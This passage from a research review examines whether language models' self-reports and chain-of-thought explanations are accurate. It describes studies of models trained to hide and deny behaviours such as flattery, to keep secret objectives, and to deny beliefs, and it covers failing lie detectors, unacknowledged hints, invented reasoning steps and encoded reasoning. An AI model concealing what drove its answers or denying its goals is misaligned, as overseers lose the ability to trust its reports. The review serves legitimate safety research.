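
Atticus Wang and colleagues trained a model to be risk-seeking using only a *steering vector*, a single vector added to its activations, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey takes this as a sign that this kind of self-awareness comes partly from a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. But the vector may have changed how the model wrote in general, not only how it described itself, as with Martorell and Bianchi's steered moods.

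Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that the effects of steering on self-reports and on behavior can diverge. They built steering vectors in several ways and added each one while a model filled in questionnaires and, separately, while it played two games. In one game the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other it decides how far to pump up a balloon. In both, going further earns more but risks a loss. The researchers counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

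Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people, or of broader personality types, changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and choices in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's own choices changed its choices in all 16 tests but hardly affected its answers. Vectors made from instructions to take risks in a particular game seemed to change both, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained once the researchers removed cues such as a tendency to pick larger quantities. The researchers could also make a model describe itself as bolder while it played more cautiously, or the other way round, by combining a vector that changed answers with one that changed choices and reversing one of them. This worked for 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model.

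Questionnaire answers therefore poorly predict how these models will play. It is less clear that the study separated what a model says about a goal from the goal itself. Vectors made from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Such a vector may make the model turn over more cards without increasing its preference for risk, which would not count as changing a goal in the sense used here. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. Atkinson's models of about that size also reported badly, so larger models might show a closer link between what they say and how they play.

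### Preferences that nobody planted

Models also have preferences that no experimenter gave them. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that state such preferences also act on them. The researchers asked five leading models to compare 72 entities that a user might donate to. The models answered consistently. A ranking built from thousands of pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with the ranking they gave when asked directly.

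In separate conversations, the researchers posed as users who wanted advice on donating. The models' advice correlated with their stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models were also more likely to refuse when the options included entities they liked less. This is weaker support for self-reports than the high correlations suggest, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A model could give matching answers to both from the same associations, even if the preference guided nothing else it did.

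Slama and colleagues therefore tried tasks where the preference had no bearing on the right answer. They told the models that correct answers to a reading test would win money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks involving web search and computer security, they found no effect, but they had too little data to detect a small one. They could not tell whether the models' training to be helpful had suppressed their preferences or the preferences were shallow associations that affect little besides advice.

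The same gap appears in economic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to models' answers outside the games to predict their final moves. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. The size of the errors about a partner's payoff or the environment varied by game and model.

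In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models explain individual choices. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression, like the one for Samsa's washing machines, to the choices on 400 problems. It predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on 100 new problems. To find what had driven a choice, they multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute, then took the attribute that most supported the predicted choice. The models named that attribute 61.0% of the time.

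Some of the disagreement is harmless. When two attributes contribute almost equally, there may be no fact about which one mattered more, and disagreement was much more common in the closest cases (42%) than in the clearest (11%). But when the model and the regression disagreed, the regression was usually the better guide. In 314 such cases, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description of both options. The choice changed in 59.2% of cases when they removed the attribute the regression had identified, and in 36.0% when they removed the one the model had named.

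They also asked fresh copies of the models to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the regression's top attribute 61.3% of the time, about as often as the models' own statements did. So making the choice seems to have given the models little information about it beyond what they could have worked out from the description of the options.

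### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A developer already knows the preferences she planted in a model, but she also wants to learn about goals that she did not plant and cannot easily measure. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed a way to do this. The developer trains a model to answer many kinds of questions about itself that have known answers, such as how accurate it is on a topic or which part of a text most influenced its reply. She then tests it on categories of question that she held back from training. If it does well even on categories quite unlike the ones in training, there is some reason to trust its answers where nobody knows the truth. Perez and Long had desires, pain and consciousness in mind, but the procedure is not specific to these.

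To find out how much of an answer comes from introspection, they suggest training a second model, as a control, on similar questions that don't require it. The main model learns to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", while the control learns to answer the same question about accuracy in general. Suppose the main model then reports some desire 60% of the time and the control reports it 50% of the time. The odds are 1.5 for the main model and 1 for the control, so the introspective training has raised them by half. Anything both models learned from human writing should affect them about equally.

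Binder and colleagues tried a narrow form of such training by teaching models to predict properties of their own answers. Plunkett and colleagues came closer to the full proposal. They trained their models to report the weights correctly for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini. They also tested the models on new characters, for whom the models had only the preferences they already assumed. Training on reports raised those correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

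So the skill carried over from planted preferences to unplanted ones, as Perez and Long had hoped, but not very far, since the models were still reporting five weights in the same format. Common sense is also useful again with unplanted preferences. A model that assumes a character wants a cheap, quiet washing machine will choose accordingly, and could describe those choices correctly without drawing on anything that guided them. Some of the gain may also come from learning to use a scale from −100 to 100.

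Perez and Long saw several ways their proposal could fail. A model might answer unfamiliar questions by imitating what people write about themselves, or by giving answers that human raters have rewarded. Developers could filter text about a state, such as desire, out of the training data, but the model might then be unable to discuss it. A model might also answer strategically if it expected its answers to affect what happens to it. Finally, the training could change the states it is supposed to reveal.

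Good results on the held-back questions would not prove that a model has a general ability to report on itself. Developers can check those answers too, so the model might just be saying what they would mark correct, as in Friedl and colleagues' weather example. Success on very different categories would still be some evidence, because a model without that general ability would need a separate trick for each category.

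It is easy to train self-reports towards the wrong target. Plunkett's team rewarded the models for reporting the weights the researchers had tried to instil, not the slightly different weights the models had learned. They had a good reason, since they wanted to prevent the models from improving just by reporting their leftover common-sense preferences. But a developer who trained a model to report the goals she *meant* to give it would teach it to leave out any difference between those goals and its actual ones, which is the information she most needs.

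### Knowing a goal and denying it

A model with good access to its goals might still not report them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Many readily admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they trained the models further not to admit it. The models then confessed far less often but still behaved in the same way. An AI agent investigating them could often spot habits such as flattery from ordinary conversation, even when the model would not admit to them.

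These models are lying only if they believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to deny a behaviour may have come to believe the denial, or may produce it by reflex when the subject comes up. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models that researchers had used to study lying and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A lie detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

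They therefore trained 13 models that reveal the belief in their chain of thought. One model believes that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then answers that it has no information. The translation is good evidence of what the model believes, because the belief affects its work even when nobody has asked about it. Similarly, if a model denies having a goal, researchers could check whether the goal influences its decisions on unrelated tasks.

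Cooney and colleagues then tried four lie detectors, three of which used the model's activations or the probabilities of its answers. On models that had only been told to lie, these three typically had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The fourth detector, another model that read the chain of thought, still reached 0.82. But the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies, which gave this detector an advantage it might not have on other models. They point out that confirming what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they already have some way of catching.

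Training can also make models more forthcoming. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes when asked whether its previous answer was true. They then put an objective in the instructions of both the original and retrained models and told them to keep it secret. The original model denied having an objective, while the retrained model nearly always admitted it, although its training had never mentioned objectives. Perez and Long hoped for this kind of transfer, but the experiment showed a transfer of willingness to tell. The model could read the objective in its instructions, so the experiment did not test whether a model can find a goal that exists only in its weights.

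Cooney and colleagues think training could probably produce a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, even if the model is honest. If asked, such a model would sincerely deny having the goal, and a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial. They conclude that developers also need to look for unwanted goals directly, without relying on what the model believes about itself.

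## Reports about reasoning: checking stated reasons against what changed the answer

The most successful lie detector that Cooney and colleagues tried was a model that read another model's chain of thought. Developers also read chains of thought to find out why a model gave an answer, assuming that the written reasoning produced it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this assumption is by having a model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. They found that the central claims of about 22% of the papers depended on it. Among the 35 medical papers, the figure was 40%.

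### Reasoning before the answer, explanations after it

A model reads its chain of thought while it produces the answer, so the text can be part of the computation. An explanation the model gives afterwards can't have influenced the answer, and it will be accurate only if the model guesses correctly or can recover what happened from its activations or the text.

The same sentence can therefore be true in a chain of thought and false in a later explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, claimed that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. According to Barez and colleagues, the tracing had found features for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", which is more like looking a sum up in a table. If the model had written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" before answering, it might have used that step, because the 1 would have been in the text for it to read. Barez and colleagues treat the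 case as an omission because the model left out its shortcut, but the model also claimed to have taken steps that the tracing did not find, which seems worse.

Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining is similar, and later research supports it. Šekrst and Geld cite Fox and colleagues' 2011 analysis of 94 studies. On average, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how accurately people did a task, but having to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance.

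But a chain of thought differs from thinking aloud. A person who stops talking can go on thinking, whereas a model that stops writing loses the steps it would have read back. Researchers want thinking aloud to leave a person's performance unchanged, but developers have models write out their reasoning because it improves the answers. If developers reward correct answers during training, the model learns to write whatever leads to them, and if they reward reasoning that readers like, it learns to write that. The model can earn either reward with text that doesn't describe its computation.

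A model explaining its answer afterwards may have an advantage over Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers because it may be able to reread its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models admit what that reasoning contained. The researchers asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out, either because the model hated humans or because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and asked the model why he was missing.

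| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still included the item | Later explanations that gave the planted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hateful | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hateful | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hateful | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 14% | 14% |

Without a planted reason, over 99% of lists included the expected item, so the written reasoning influenced the answers. The later explanations mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item was on the list.

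Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal the influence. The results for Qwen3-235B fit that conclusion, since it gave the plausible reason far more often than the hateful one. It had presumably read the planted sentence, because it could hardly have guessed the story about pseudo-scientific groups. Qwen3-8B rarely gave either reason, so its results don't distinguish concealment from a failure to look back at the planted sentence.

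### The hint test

Researchers usually check a chain of thought with a version of Nisbett and Wilson's design. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether it gives the professor's belief as a reason. Researchers can find the individual answers that changed because the same model answers with and without the cue, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of people.

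acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the cue / all switched answers

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, first without a cue and then with a cue that always points to an option it didn't choose the first time. With the cue, 60 answers stay the same, 30 switch to the suggested option and 10 change to one of the other two. If the model's reasoning gives the cue as a reason for 12 of the 30 switches, the rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 answers don't count because the model didn't switch to the suggested option.

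The 10 answers that changed to an option nobody had suggested show that some of the model's answers are unstable. If unstable answers are equally likely to land on any of the three remaining options, about 5 of the 30 switches would have happened without the cue. The model was right not to credit the cue in those cases, and the true rate could be as high as 12/25, or 48%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that answers and explanations can both vary between runs, so a single run is not definitive evidence. Repeating each question with and without the cue would show how many switches the cue caused.

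In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

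Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Hao and colleagues note that the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish the models' full reasoning, so outsiders can't easily run this test on them.

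| What the hint said | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, changed too few answers to compare. Among the other five, the models least often acknowledged following answers they had supposedly given before, and most often acknowledged using stolen ones. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

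These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning had depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models, so it could count a mere mention. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is nearly twice Chen's, but this doesn't show that the model's reasoning had become more accurate, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's definition was broader, and the model itself may have changed.

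By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but answers to multiple-choice questions may omit the hint just because they are short. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

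The acknowledgement rate also ignores answers that the hint did not change, so a model that credited the hint every time would score 100%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included cases where the user's stated opinion matched the answer the model would have given anyway. After Qwen3.5-397B had judged whether a person was in the right, they asked it why, and it never credited the user's opinion. After training on explanations of its own behaviour, it credited the opinion in 61% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 31% of cases where it had not. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts as an outsider, credited the user's opinion every time, whether or not it had changed the answer.

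A hint test with both kinds of case can validate a model's reports about one planted cue, but not its other stated reasons or its reports about causes that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues found an unplanted cause in a case that closely resembles the stocking experiment. They asked a small Qwen model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when they moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

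### Incomplete or false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers read too much into the hint test. An unmentioned hint shows that the stated reasoning is incomplete, but the reasons given may still be true and may have affected the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for answer C, and those arguments might then persuade it, much as the moving cord may have led Maier's professor to think of monkeys.

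They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of those chains of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%, so in those cases the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence on the answer could pass through reasoning that never mentioned it.

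They also generated up to 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% in Gemma with 16 chains, but stayed below 50% in the other two models. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra chains made little difference. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each chain has only a 15% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it about 93% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁶), while a developer who reads one chain will still miss the hint 85% of the time.

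Barez and colleagues set a higher standard. They require that each step matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the stated reasoning, that the reasoning include every critical cause, and that its steps be sound. The reasoning need not describe every internal computation, but a hint that reverses the answer is a critical cause. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call a report that is accurate but incomplete. A developer looking for hidden influences needs to know about the omitted hint either way, while someone checking a proof may care only about the written steps.

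Some written steps are false as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that Anthropic gave to a model with the hint that the answer was 4. In its reasoning, the model gave the value of a cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get the 0.8 it needed. A hint test would have missed this invented step because it records only whether the model credited the hint in its reasoning.

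*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning in which the same model reached opposite answers to the same question. After the researchers removed the part that said what the answer was based on, these pairs were 96% as similar as pairs that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. If the same steps can lead to either answer, they probably didn't determine which one the model gave. However, two arguments can be similar overall and still differ in the one sentence that determines the answer.

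### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Models can do some reasoning without writing it down, as when Claude represented "spider" in its J-space while working out how many legs the animal has. But each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can take before it has to write something. For a longer problem, it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. When it has to do this, its chain of thought is much better evidence of how it reached the answer, because it could not have reached the answer without writing one.

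Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by deleting or corrupting them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes deleting steps and counting how often the answer changed. Three models, including a version of Claude Opus, changed their answers 28 to 35% of the time on tasks with conflicting cues, such as a film review that praised the story but not the acting. MiniMax-M2.5 changed its answer at least 66% of the time on every task, and got nothing right when it had to answer directly. Even on reviews with a single cue, deleting a step always changed its answer. Such a simple task shouldn't need written reasoning, so the dependence probably reflects how the model learned to answer more than the difficulty of the problem.

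*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a complementary test, inserting errors into the reasoning and measuring how they affect what follows. A model that ignores an error must be getting the right value from somewhere else. Models also ignore their own mistakes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. A careful reader can spot this without access to the model's internals.

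Deleting or corrupting a model's stated reasoning can show that the answer depends on that text, but not that the text means what it appears to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text in ways human readers can't see. Deleting such text would change the answer, just as deleting openly stated reasoning would.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

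If a stated reason guided an answer, it should help a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions. Suppose a model gives a patient's age as its main reason for answering that he probably has heart disease. A reader would expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same test results, and can check by asking the model about such a patient.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and each altered question differed from the original in a few details. Five other models predicted the answers, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

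score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 points it could have gained. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. The researchers varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead. They argue that this test will stay useful longer than hint tests, because stronger models switch their answers in response to hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to score.

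Most of the benefit did not require self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with observers. Scores for the five model families fell from 30–36% to 28–33%, so another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The models' own explanations were still consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some models may have gained this advantage by rereading their reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before answering, also had a small advantage.

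Even if explanations help on average, an individual explanation can also be badly misleading. In the ten models for which the researchers give figures, 6 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that when the numbers are equal, it avoids active measures on principle. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, even though the numbers were still equal.

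Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using both human users and models as predictors, and also got positive results. But when Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviours and mistakes in open-ended conversations, the models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five predictors that could already read the transcript. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

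The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A description of a heart patient lists a handful of features, and an explanation only has to identify which of them mattered. The causes that Karvonen and colleagues found were much harder to guess. Gemma misdescribed what a short function did in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Few people would guess that the names caused the errors, and the model may be no better at guessing this.

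The prediction test can show that a model's explanations are, on average, a useful guide to its answers in similar cases. It can't show that any one explanation is true, or that the model consulted its own processing to produce it, because a good guess about how such models decide would help predict its answers just as much. The test also works only when researchers can ask the altered question, and a developer who can do that doesn't need the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that explanations would be most valuable where no clean edit is possible, such as when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved as it did because it suspected it was being tested but never said so.
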